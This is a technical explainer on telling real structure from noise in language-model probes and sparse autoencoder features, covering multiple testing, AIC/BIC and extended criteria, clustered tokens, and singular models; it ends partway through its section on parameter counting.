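# How to tell whether a probe or sparse feature in a neural network reflects real structure or noise

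## What probes and sparse features claim, and how noise can imitate them

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Interpretability researchers search these vectors for concepts that people would recognise, mostly with two tools. A probe is a small supervised model, usually linear, trained to predict a label, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Both tools produce results from almost any data, so anyone who reports a finding has to show that it reflects the network and not chance, the input text or the tool.

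Probes and correlations can appear to reveal learned structure even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper, reports an experiment on BERT, a language model, with all its trained weights replaced by random numbers. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through this network and averaged each sentence's token activations at every layer. They then computed the principal components of the averages (the directions along which they vary most) and correlated each one with the sentences' positive or negative labels. Some of the correlations were statistically significant. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

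The paper's title refers to a brain-imaging study by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Of 8,064 voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides space), 16 seemed to respond to the photographs, but none did after a correction for the number of tests.

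*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls its BERT example the easy case because correcting for multiple tests removes the apparent finding. That explanation fits the correlations better than the probe. With random weights, each word still gets its own fixed vector, so a sentence's average activation probably keeps some information about which words occurred, and the words of a film review predict its verdict. If so, the probe picked up a real association, but one that comes from the text, not from training.

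### How the two tools work

A logistic probe, the standard linear kind for yes-or-no labels, turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

$$P(y=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights with as many entries as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. The vector $w$ is the probe's direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the more confident the prediction. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ with the highest likelihood, which is the probability the probe assigns to the observed labels, not the probability that the weights are correct. If a probe assigns 0.8 to the correct label of each of three sentences, the likelihood is 0.8³ = 0.512, compared with 0.5³ = 0.125 for coin-flipping. In practice, people use the logarithms, −0.67 and −2.08, because they add up across sentences.

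High likelihood on the training sentences means little when activations have many coordinates and there are few sentences. In the base version of BERT, an activation has 768 coordinates. If 300 such vectors are linearly independent, some choice of $w$ will perfectly reproduce any labelling of them, even one made by tossing a coin. Classical statistics was developed for the opposite case, with few variables and many observations, as Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which researchers fit the probe on nine tenths of the sentences, score it on the remaining tenth, and repeat with a different tenth until every sentence has been used once for testing.

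SAEs start from a hypothesis called superposition, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes as a network's packing of more features than it has neurons into overlapping directions. (A feature is the property of the input, or the direction in activation space, that a researcher claims to have found.) An SAE tries to unpack them. Its encoder computes a long vector $z$ of non-negative numbers from the activation, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and sums the results into a reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises

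$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

where the first term charges for bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the entries of $z$, for activity. Each unit of $z$, with its activation value and its direction, is a latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. One would rather charge for the number of active latents directly, but that count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and so gives training nothing to follow, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field. They add that designers usually fix the length of each direction. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry of $z$ and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

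Two numbers describe a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token; designs that fix this number outright commonly set it between 32 and 150. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

with $\bar h$ the mean activation. Both can look good for a dictionary of meaningless directions. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) points out, so there is no answer key to mark a dictionary against. The names of latents come afterwards, when a person or another language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes down what they seem to share.

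### What a p-value measures

A null hypothesis is an assumption, usually of no effect, that a researcher adopts to see how badly the data fit it. A test statistic, such as a correlation, measures the misfit. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value also doesn't identify which assumption failed. The effect may exist, the sentences may not be independent of one another, or somebody may have chosen to report the result because its p-value was small.

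With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.113 in either direction is enough for p < 0.05, the customary cut-off. A component that shares only 1.3% of its variance with the sentiment label therefore counts as significant. Among 240 components with no relation to the label, about 12 will also pass by chance. With 100,000 independent observations, a correlation of about 0.006 is enough. Activations are quick to collect, so a researcher can easily reject "no relation at all" when the relation is too weak to matter. The choice of null hypothesis therefore matters more in interpretability than the size of the p-value. Beating guessing is a much weaker test for a probe than beating the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

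### Five claims behind the word "real"

Someone who calls a probe or a latent real may be claiming any of the following.

1. *The association holds beyond the sample.* A sentiment probe would also work on reviews that nobody used to fit it or to choose it among others.
2. *The association exceeds what the input or an untrained network already gives.* Activations are a function of the input, so they cannot hold more information about a label than the text does. What training can add is a form that a simple probe reads more easily, and the claim is always about a gain over some stated comparison.
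3. *The data single out this particular direction.* The averages of 300 sentences vary along at most 299 dimensions. In a space of 768 dimensions, that leaves at least 469 in which one can move the probe's weight vector (and adjust $b$) without altering a single prediction on those sentences. The predictions may be sound while the direction is largely an accident of the fitting procedure.
4. *The feature matches the concept in its name.* Barez and colleagues give the case of a latent for "starts with S" that stays silent on the word "short", because a latent specific to that word has absorbed part of its direction. The pattern exists, but the name is wrong for it.
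5. *The network uses it.* Later layers read the direction, and a change to it changes the output. An activation can also carry information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream ever reads.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts claims into six levels, with finer distinctions among the causal ones. It separates the claim that a network behaves the same when reconstructions replace its activations from the claim that intervening on one feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway. The top level requires the explanation to predict the results of interventions that were not used to build it. There is no separate level for feature names, which is a real omission for SAEs because the name is usually what people repeat.

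According to its text, a level does not necessarily imply the one before it, and the same is true of the five claims. For example, a trained network may well rely on word identity that its input embeddings (the vectors it assigns to words before any layer runs) already supply, in which case the fifth claim is true and the second is false. A latent may also turn up with the same direction every time and still have a misleading name.

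### Four ways for the evidence to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as an estimate, like any other estimate in statistics. The researcher fixes a distribution $\mu$ of questions $q$ about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of the distance between the true answer $a(q)$ and the answer $S_e(q)$ that follows from explanation $e$. The error of the explanation is then

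$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(a(q),S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

For a probe, the admissible explanations are linear functions, each question is which label goes with an activation, and $D$ is the number of mistakes. The paper describes four failures, which the formula helps to distinguish.

Estimation error arises when limited data or an unstable procedure leads the researcher to an explanation other than the one with the lowest $L$. For example, the correlations in the untrained BERT would very likely appear in a different set of components if the researcher used another 300 sentences. Estimation error casts doubt on the claim that an association holds beyond the sample, and also on the claim to a particular direction if a second fit on fresh data gives a different one. Ordinary statistical practices such as larger samples, repeated runs and corrections for multiple tests can handle most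 of it.

Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation has a high $L$. Suppose a layer encodes two yes-or-no properties along two axes, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is "yes" exactly when the two properties differ. No straight line classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly, and the logistic probe with the highest likelihood gives every input a probability of one half. More data will not help, so a researcher who looked only at linear probes would deny the first claim although the association is perfect. SAEs tend to lead to the opposite error, accepting a claim that is false. Barez and colleagues cite work on features that spread over several interacting subspaces. An SAE can represent such a structure only as single directions, and naming each one separately would misdescribe the whole, which puts the third and fourth claims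 in doubt.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest failure, in which several incompatible explanations reach the same lowest $L$. Its example is a network with an input $X$ of 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ that both copy $X$, and an output of 1 if either node is 1. To test an explanation, the researcher sets every node outside it to zero and checks the output. "$A$ alone", "$B$ alone" and "both" all pass without error. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify a single answer, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, but additional tests can. If the researcher forces $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the output becomes 1, which "$B$ alone" gets wrong. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out "$A$ alone" in the same way, leaving only "both".

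This threatens the third claim and, less obviously, the fifth. A researcher who only switches off $A$ sees no change in the output and may conclude that the network ignores $A$. SAE directions are ambiguous in a related way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that when a method identifies only a subspace, every rotation of the axes within it fits the evidence equally well, so the evidence does not support the names given to individual axes.

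How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a sentiment detector for reviews like those in the sample can use any of the equivalent probe directions. These directions give different results on new kinds of text, where activations vary along dimensions that did not vary in the sample. Identifiability matters most to someone who believes that the network has one true set of features, because without it no evidence of the chosen kind could pick out that set.

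In the remaining failure, the researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a common case, in which high probe accuracy shows that some function of the activations predicts a concept, but the write-up says that the model "encodes" the concept, and readers take this to mean that the model uses it. The probe on the untrained BERT is an example of this failure. Its accuracy may have been a good estimate of how well sentiment can be read from those vectors, but it would be a mistake to write that "BERT has learned to represent sentiment", which asserts the second claim and suggests the fourth and fifth. A larger sample makes this failure worse because it narrows the error bars on the measured quantity without testing the claim. Comparison with untrained networks, which the paper turns into a p-value test,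 addresses the second claim but doesn't show whether the feature is named correctly or whether the model uses it.

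## Penalised fit, or how AIC and BIC judge a probe

An extra weight can never lower the highest likelihood a probe reaches on its training labels, because training can always set that weight to zero. Larger probes therefore fit at least as well as the smaller ones they contain, even when the additional weights capture nothing. The standard remedy in statistics is to charge for every parameter and compare the totals. Akaike published his information criterion (AIC) in 1974, and Schwarz published the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978:

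$$\text{AIC}=-2\ln L+2k\qquad\qquad \text{BIC}=-2\ln L+k\ln n$$

Here $L$ is the highest likelihood the model reaches, $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $n$ is the number of labelled examples. A lower AIC or BIC is better, but only differences between models of the same labels are meaningful.

As a rule of thumb, adding one feature whose correlation with a yes-or-no label is $r$ lowers $-2\ln L$ by about $nr^2$, where $n$ is the number of labels. With 1,500 labels and a correlation of 0.05, the reduction is about 3.75. This is more than AIC's penalty of 2 but less than BIC's penalty of $\ln 1{,}500 \approx 7.3$, so adding the feature improves AIC but worsens BIC.

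### Where the two charges come from

AIC estimates the misfit, measured by $-2\ln L$, that the fitted model would have on a fresh sample of the same size. Suppose $\theta^*$ is the parameter vector that predicts best in the whole population and $\hat\theta$ is the one that training finds. If the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic near its peak, $\hat\theta$ has a lower misfit than $\theta^*$ on the training sample, by an average of 1 per parameter, because training fitted some of the noise. On a fresh sample, the same chance error gives $\hat\theta$ a higher misfit than $\theta^*$, also by an average of 1 per parameter. The training misfit is therefore too low by 2 per parameter on average, so AIC adds $2k$ for a model with $k$ parameters.

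The correction works well when there are few models to compare. Gerardos and Ronceray (2025), in *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics*, simulated a jittering particle 1,000 times and fitted the force on it with both a crude one-parameter formula and a nine-parameter polynomial. AIC favoured the crude formula for short recordings and the polynomial for long ones. It switched at the recording length where the polynomial's actual error, which they knew because they had simulated the force, dropped below the crude formula's.

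BIC comes from a different question, namely how probable the data are under a model before anyone has chosen its parameters. The answer, called the marginal likelihood, averages the likelihood over a prior distribution $\pi(\theta)$:

$$\int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta\;\approx\; L(\hat\theta)\times C\,n^{-k/2}$$

With many observations, only parameter values close to $\hat\theta$ contribute much. The likelihood has a bell-shaped peak there whose width in each direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so $k$ parameters give a factor of $n^{-k/2}$. Taking $-2\ln$ of the right-hand side gives BIC plus a remainder that does not grow with $n$. Foygel and Drton (2011) write out this remainder in *Bayesian Model Choice and Information Criteria in Sparse Generalized Linear Models*. It contains the prior density at $\hat\theta$ and the curvature of the peak. If two models were equally probable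 beforehand, a BIC difference of 10 corresponds to odds of about $e^{5}$, or 148 to 1.

AIC is meant to find the model that predicts best, and BIC the smallest model that contains the process behind the data. Under suitable conditions, the probability that BIC finds that model approaches one as the sample grows. AIC has no such guarantee. By Wilks' theorem, a useless parameter lowers $-2\ln L$ by an amount that follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of a squared standard normal variable). Gerardos and Ronceray point out that this amount exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with a probability of 15.7%, however large the sample.

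BIC aims to identify the model that generated the data, which suits probes poorly because nobody believes that a logistic function of activations produced the sentiment labels of film reviews. Foygel and Drton mention a related objection from the literature, that choosing the "true" variables isn't well defined when many coefficients are merely close to zero. With 100,000 independent labels, a latent can pass BIC even if its correlation with them is only 0.011.

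AIC and BIC mainly help test the first of the five claims behind the word "real", that an association holds beyond the sample. They add nothing to the raw likelihoods when the same probe is compared on a trained and an untrained network, because $k$ and $n$ are the same for both and the penalties cancel.

The derivations rest on assumptions that probing studies often violate:

- The $n$ examples are independent of one another.
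- The number of parameters stays fixed while $n$ becomes large.
- The likelihood has a single peak at finite parameter values. (Probes with hidden layers also violate this in a way that calls for a different complexity charge, which the next section explains.)
- The researcher chose a few candidate models before looking at the data.

### A dense probe on coin-toss labels

Suppose a researcher collects 1,500 activations with 768 coordinates each and labels them by tossing a fair coin, so the labels have no real relationship to the activations. The logistic probe has 768 weights and a bias, which gives $k=769$ parameters.

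A counting theorem by Thomas Cover gives the chance that the probe will nevertheless classify every example correctly. If the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments, the probability that a random labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions is linearly separable is

$$P=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

This equals the probability of getting at most 768 heads in 1,499 tosses. The expected number of heads is 749.5 and the standard deviation is 19.4, so a flat boundary will perfectly separate two randomly assigned classes about 84% of the time.

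Whenever that happens, the maximum-likelihood weights don't exist either. Every time you double all the weights of a separating probe, each predicted probability moves closer to the correct label and the likelihood rises. With repeated doubling, the likelihood approaches 1 and $-2\ln L$ approaches 0, but no finite set of weights reaches these limits. Software still returns an answer, because it either stops after a certain number of steps or penalises large weights by default, so the user may never notice.

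If we use the limiting value of zero for the misfit, the scores are as follows.

| Model | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant probability of one half | 2,079 | 2,081 | 2,087 |
| Probe with 769 parameters | 0 | 1,538 | 5,624 |

By AIC, the probe fitted to pure noise comes out ahead by more than 500 points. AIC is supposed to estimate the misfit on fresh data, so 1,538 should be roughly the probe's misfit on 1,500 new coin tosses. But the probe would get about half of them wrong while being extremely confident in every answer. If it assigned 0.99 to each answer and got half of them right, its misfit would be about 6,900, and that figure rises without limit as the weights grow. The derivation of AIC assumes many observations per parameter, and here there are about two.

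The constant model has the lower BIC, which is the correct result here, but it would also have the lower BIC against a perfect probe. If the labels were real and the probe could classify every future example without error, its misfit on the training labels would still be zero and its BIC would still be 5,624. The constant model's misfit grows by 1.39 per label, while the probe's penalty grows only logarithmically, and the two totals meet at about 4,700 labels. Below that number, a 769-parameter probe loses even if it fits the labels perfectly, so its rejection by BIC gives no information about the activations.

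The usual rule of thumb is that random labels become separable once there are fewer than two examples per dimension. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, attribute the large-sample version of this rule to Cover and show that it holds only for balanced labels without signal. For Gaussian inputs, they derive the exact ratio of dimensions to examples above which finite maximum-likelihood weights almost never exist. This ratio falls below one half when the labels depend on the inputs, and also when one class is more common. With 90% of the labels in one class and no signal, it is 0.255. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, finite weights existed in every run below a ratio of 0.24 and in none above 0.28. For 768 dimensions, 0.255 corresponds to about 3,000 labels, so someone probing for a property that occurs in a tenth of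 the examples can easily have too few labels without suspecting it.

Activations are not Gaussian, but the result does not seem to depend heavily on that assumption. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends it to elliptical distributions, which have the same stretched-sphere shape as a Gaussian but can have heavier tails. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) reports that the transition is already sharp at finite sample sizes, and that existing bias corrections for high-dimensional logistic regression do not apply on the side of the transition where the weights diverge. A researcher can use linear programming, as Candès and Sur did, to check directly whether any weight vector classifies every example correctly.

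### The price of choosing the best latent

SAEs only seem to avoid the problem, because the parameter count leaves out the search for a latent. Testing one latent against a label adds one parameter instead of 768, but people usually compute the correlation of every latent with the label and report the largest. The fitted model has one weight however many latents they searched.

Take a dictionary of 16,384 latents, none of which is related to the 1,500 labels, and treat the latents as independent of each other. The probability that every gain stays below $x$ is then

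$$P(\text{largest gain}<x)=\left[P(\chi^2_1<x)\right]^{16{,}384}$$

The largest gain has a mode of about 16 and a median of 16.8, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.106. BIC's penalty is 7.3, so the best null latent will pass easily, along with about 111 others. A larger sample helps very little because the best null gain does not depend on $n$ and BIC's penalty grows only as $\log n$, reaching 11.5 at 100,000 independent labels.

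The extended BIC, which Chen and Chen proposed in 2008 for regression with very many candidate variables, changes the prior probabilities of the models. Ordinary BIC treats each model as equally probable in advance. With 16,384 candidates, this makes "some single latent matters" 16,384 times as probable as "no latent matters" before anyone has seen the data. The extended version instead gives each model size the same total probability and divides it equally among the models of that size. Any particular one-latent model then starts at 1/16,384 of the probability of the empty model, which adds 2 ln 16,384 = 19.4 to its score. For $M$ candidates, the general formula in Foygel and Drton is

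$$\text{EBIC}_\gamma=-2\ln L+k\ln n+2\gamma k\ln M$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much of the new charge applies. With $\gamma=1$, a single latent has to gain 7.3 + 19.4 = 26.7.

Foygel and Drton also show that if the number of candidates grows like $n^\kappa$, the extended BIC finds the smallest true model in the long run provided that $\gamma>1-1/(2\kappa)$. Ordinary BIC has $\gamma=0$ and therefore needs $\kappa<1/2$, which means fewer candidates than the square root of the sample size. For 16,384 latents, that would require more than 268 million independent labels. The theorem also requires that small sets of candidates not be close to redundant, a condition that fails if a dictionary contains near-duplicates. Finally, the true coefficients must be large compared with $\sqrt{\ln(nM)/n}$, which is 0.11 in this example, so the theorem does not cover weak effects.

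Gerardos and Ronceray arrive at a similar charge without priors. Their problem was to find the equation of motion of a noisy system by selecting a few terms from a library of possible ones. They worked out the distribution of the largest gain among all the superfluous terms and set the charge high enough for that gain to exceed it only with a small probability $\alpha$, which the user chooses. They call the criterion PASTIS, for Parsimonious Stochastic Inference. On the scale used here it is

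$$-2\ln L+2k\ln\frac{M}{\alpha}$$

With the usual setting of $\alpha=0.001$, the PASTIS penalty for one of 16,384 latents is 33.2. The extended BIC with $\gamma=1$ gives the same penalty as PASTIS when $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$, so at 1,500 labels it is equivalent to PASTIS with a tolerated error of about 2.6%. This equivalent tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, whereas PASTIS keeps the value of $\alpha$ that the user chose.

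| Criterion | Charge for one latent | Correlation needed at 1,500 labels | Null latents expected to pass, of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 | 0.037 | 2,577 |
| BIC | 7.3 | 0.070 | 112 |
| Extended BIC (γ = 1) | 26.7 | 0.133 | 0.004 |
| PASTIS (α = 0.001) | 33.2 | 0.149 | 0.0001 |

The last entry is well below the nominal 0.001 because the derivation rounds several quantities conservatively. In the doctoral thesis *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*, Gerardos (2025) gives a more exact error formula but keeps the simpler penalty because it is easier to understand.

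The thesis compares the criteria on simulated systems whose equations are known. In one of them, the true equations had 19 terms and the library had 110. Given enough data, PASTIS recovered exactly the right set of terms in nearly all of the 100 simulations. AIC added superfluous terms however long the recording was. BIC also recovered the right set, usually with more data, although in two of the three systems it did better than PASTIS at intermediate recording lengths. The benchmark supports the reasoning about search, but its libraries had at most 110 terms and 100 simulations cannot verify an error rate of one in a thousand, so the 0.0001 in the table is not a reliable figure for a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

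The chi-squared distribution is also less reliable for sparse features, because it describes the gain of a useless feature only when many examples inform its weight. Suppose a useless latent is active on only five of the 1,500 examples, always with the same strength. All five have the same label with probability one in sixteen, and the gain is then 6.9. Under the chi-squared formula, the chance of a gain that large is less than one in a hundred. A real feature can also be missed if it is sparse, since a latent active on fewer than 20 examples cannot reach a gain of 26.7 even if it predicts the label perfectly whenever it is active. Studying rare latents therefore requires collecting examples on which they are active instead of relying on a random sample.

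$M$ must also include everything the researcher tried. Searching one dictionary of this size at each of 32 layers gives 524,288 candidates and raises the extended BIC penalty to 33.7. Different token positions, label definitions and SAE variants count too, and people seldom record them. A simpler solution is to search on one half of the examples and test the best candidate once on the other half. The test involves no search, so the ordinary BIC penalty applies, which is 6.6 for 750 labels. Each step then has only half the data.

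The penalty also doesn't help to choose between two latents that each add one parameter, because it is the same for both and the one with the higher likelihood wins. Gerardos and Ronceray found that when PASTIS failed, it was mostly because a wrong model of the correct size fitted the data better than the true one. Dictionaries with several similar latents are prone to this error, so a large margin over the empty model is evidence of an association, but not evidence that the winning latent is the right direction. A researcher who wants a list of associated latents, and can accept a known share of false ones, would do better with the false discovery rate methods described in a later section.

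### Tokens from the same document

Every calculation so far assumed independent labels, but activations usually come from running text, where tokens in the same document share a topic, an author and often a label. For example, a dataset of 100,000 tokens might come from 500 film reviews of 200 tokens each. If the label is the review's sentiment, all 200 tokens in a review have the same label.

The damage depends on how similar two tokens of the same document are in both the feature and the label. Call the correlation between the feature values of two such tokens $\rho_x$, and the correlation between their labels $\rho_y$. If the feature and the label are unrelated, the chance correlation between them over $m$ tokens per document has a variance larger than in an independent sample by the factor

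$$D=1+(m-1)\,\rho_x\rho_y$$

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. For a document-level label ($\rho_y=1$) and a feature with $\rho_x=0.1$, the product of the two correlations is 0.1, so the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The effective sample size is therefore 100,000 / 20.9 ≈ 4,800, which means the 100,000 tokens carry as much information about the association as about 4,800 independent ones.

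For a noise feature in these documents, the gain in $-2\ln L$ is distributed as 20.9 times a chi-squared variable. BIC's penalty for adding the feature is ln 100,000 = 11.5. The gain would exceed this penalty 0.07% of the time if tokens were independent, but here it does so about 46% of the time. BIC would therefore accept a noise feature almost half the time, even if a researcher tested only that feature and chose it in advance.

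Because the formula contains a product, dependence does little harm when either factor is near zero. If a label varies independently from token to token, regardless of the document, $\rho_y$ is close to zero and so is the inflation, even for a feature that stays nearly constant throughout a text. Inflation is mainly a risk for labels that apply to a whole passage, such as its sentiment, topic, language or truthfulness.

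Replacing $n$ with the effective sample size in BIC raises the error rate if nothing else changes, because it lowers the penalty from 11.5 to 8.5 but leaves the gain inflated. The noise feature then passes 52% of the time. Also dividing the gain by the design effect brings the error rate down to about 0.4%. Gerardos and Ronceray faced a similar choice for their simulated trajectories. Their version of BIC uses the total duration of the recording instead of the number of snapshots, so photographing the same motion twice as often does not count as twice as much evidence.

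Clustered errors avoid estimating the two correlations. Each token contributes to the evidence for a feature the product of its centred feature value and the difference between its label and the predicted probability. The researcher adds up these contributions within each document, giving 500 totals $s_g$, and computes

$$\frac{\left(\sum_g s_g\right)^2}{\sum_g s_g^2}$$

For a noise feature, this follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the documents are independent, even if activations within a document are correlated. An even simpler method for document-level labels is to average the activations over each document and treat the 500 averages as the data. Both methods require grouping near-duplicate documents, or several excerpts from one book.

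Held-out testing needs the same care, which means splitting the data by document so that no text appears in both the training and test sets. If a researcher instead assigns tokens at random, both sets will contain tokens from every document. With only 500 documents and 768 dimensions, a linear probe can learn to recognise which document a token comes from and give it that document's label. It could then do well on the held-out tokens even if the document labels came from coin tosses.

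### Probes with a penalty, and labels the model does not fit

Most probes in practice are not maximum-likelihood probes. Ridge training subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ from the log-likelihood, which keeps the weights finite even for separable classes. It also restricts the probe, so 769 overstates how flexible the probe is. The effective degrees of freedom measure how strongly the fitted values respond to changes in the labels they were fitted to. For ridge they are

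$$\text{df}(\lambda)=\sum_j\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}$$

where $h_j$ is the curvature of the misfit $-\ln L$ along its $j$-th principal direction. Directions in which the data pin down the weight have a large $h_j$ and count almost fully. Directions in which the activations barely vary count for little.

For example, suppose 50 directions have a curvature of $9\lambda$ and the remaining 718 have a curvature of $\lambda/99$. The first group contributes 50 × 0.9 = 45 effective parameters and the second contributes 718 × 0.01 ≈ 7.2. The unpenalised bias adds one more, for a total of about 53, so AIC's penalty drops from 1,538 to about 106. The misfit also rises, because ridge fits the training labels less closely.

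The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them exactly to zero. In linear regression, its expected degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero weights. Searching through all the candidates adds degrees of freedom, but the lasso offsets this by shrinking the weights it keeps towards zero. Without shrinkage, the number of non-zero weights greatly underestimates the degrees of freedom. For example, when a researcher picks the best of 16,384 null latents and fits its weight by linear regression without shrinkage, that single weight uses about 17 degrees of freedom, the average size of the largest null gain.

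Substituting effective degrees of freedom for $k$ has a sound basis in AIC, because AIC's penalty corrects for how strongly the fit responds to the data. In BIC it is closer to a heuristic, because shrinking the fit does not change the number of directions in the Laplace approximation. It can also penalise too little. In *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*, McInerney and Burke (2024) tried alternative counts for small networks with one hidden layer. They found that these did not penalise redundant models heavily enough, so they kept the plain parameter count. Using the scores to choose $\lambda$ adds another search.

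AIC's charge of 2 per parameter also assumes that the model is approximately correct. Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, relaxes this:

$$\text{TIC}=-2\ln L+2\,\text{tr}\!\left(J^{-1}K\right)$$

$J$ is the average curvature of the misfit per example, and $K$ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients. In a correctly specified model, the two matrices are equal, the trace is $k$, and the formula reduces to AIC. If the gradients vary more across examples than the model implies, $K$ is larger and so is the penalty.

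The correction extends to clustered tokens if one computes $K$ from document totals. In the example with 500 documents, the penalty for a noise feature becomes 2 × 20.9 = 41.8. Clustering inflates the feature's gain by the same factor, so it passes 15.7% of the time, as it would under AIC with independent data. The method is hard to use for a dense probe. With 769 parameters, $J$ and $K$ each have about 296,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 1,500 examples.

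### When held-out loss is the better choice

AIC uses a formula to estimate the misfit on fresh data. Held-out loss ($-2\ln L$ on documents kept out of training) measures that misfit directly, without requiring a known $k$, a correct model or a likelihood with a finite maximum. For the probe trained on coin-toss labels, it would be far higher than the constant model's. Held-out loss is therefore the better choice for almost any dense probe, and for any probe that relies on ridge penalties or early stopping. It is also more informative than accuracy here, because accuracy does not measure the overconfidence that separable data produce.

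No published study appears to use AIC or BIC to judge a probe of a large language model. The closest work is *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), which selects probes of language representations by their marginal likelihood, the quantity that BIC approximates. It selects the best probe for each representation separately, on the grounds that a comparison between representations is fair only if each has a suitable probe. A very simple probe scores badly because it assigns the observed labels a low probability, and a very flexible one scores badly because it spreads its probability over many other possible labellings. Other work on probe selection has mostly relied on deliberately uninformative controls. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) compares two such methods and finds that they largely agree.

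Evidence from other small models suggests that the choice between the approaches depends on the purpose. McInerney and Burke used BIC to choose the inputs and hidden units of their networks for tabular data. They report that minimising out-of-sample error led to much more complex networks and only marginally better predictions, while BIC was more likely to recover the true structure. This result does not carry over directly to probes, because a probe with 768 inputs and ten hidden units has 7,701 parameters by their count. At 1,500 labels, its BIC penalty would exceed 56,000 points, while better fit could lower the score by at most 2,079. *Automated Constitutive Model Discovery by Pairing Sparse Regression Algorithms* (Urrea-Quintero, Anton and colleagues, 2025) combined AIC, BIC and cross-validation with three sparse regression methods to find equations for elastic materials, and all nine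 combinations worked well. The paper also cites comparative studies in which no criterion was always best, since the ranking depended on noise, sample size and correlations among the candidates.

Held-out loss has the same weakness as AIC in a search. In Gerardos's benchmarks, sevenfold cross-validation typically selected about twice as many terms as the true equations contained. Among thousands of latents, some useless ones will improve the held-out loss by chance, so if we choose the latent with the lowest held-out loss, that loss is no longer a fair estimate of how it will perform on new data. The final figure needs a third set of documents, not used to choose the latent, the layer or the penalty.

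The formulas are still useful when labels are scarce and the candidate models are few and small. Suppose a researcher has 300 hand-labelled sentences and wants to know whether adding a second latent to the first improves the model. Holding out a third of the sentences would weaken both the fit and the test. If the sentences are independent and the latents were named in advance, the second latent improves BIC only if it lowers $-2\ln L$ by more than ln 300 = 5.7. If it was found by searching the dictionary instead, the threshold under the extended BIC is 25.1.

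## When counting parameters misstates complexity

The parameter count $k$ in AIC and BIC is a reasonable measure of complexity for a linear probe with plenty of data. In a probe with hidden layers, an SAE or a language model, many different parameter values can produce the same predictions, so $k$ overstates the complexity.

### Regular and singular models

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a model regular if different parameter values always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how fast the model's predictions change as its parameters move, and it is positive definite if a small step in any direction changes the predictions. Models that fail either condition are singular. *Learning under Singularity* (Liu and Suzuki, 2024) adds that in a regular model the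 best parameter value must not lie on the edge of the allowed range.

A linear logistic probe is regular if its inputs are not collinear. Two settings $(w,b)$ and $(w',b')$ give the same probability for an activation $h$ only if $(w-w')\cdot h+(b-b')=0$. If this held for every activation with two different settings, one coordinate would be an exact linear function of the others. BERT's activations have one such dependence, because each layer ends with a normalisation step that gives one weighted sum of the 768 coordinates the same value for every token. A probe with 768 weights and a bias therefore has one redundant parameter, and dropping a coordinate removes the redundancy.

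Probes with hidden layers are singular. Suppose a probe has one hidden unit and its output depends on $b\tanh(a\cdot h)$, where $a$ is a vector of 768 input weights. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the best value of $b$ is zero, and all 768 entries of $a$ can then take any value without affecting the predictions. The parameter count is therefore least accurate as a measure of complexity when there is no relationship to find, which is the case a researcher wants to rule out.

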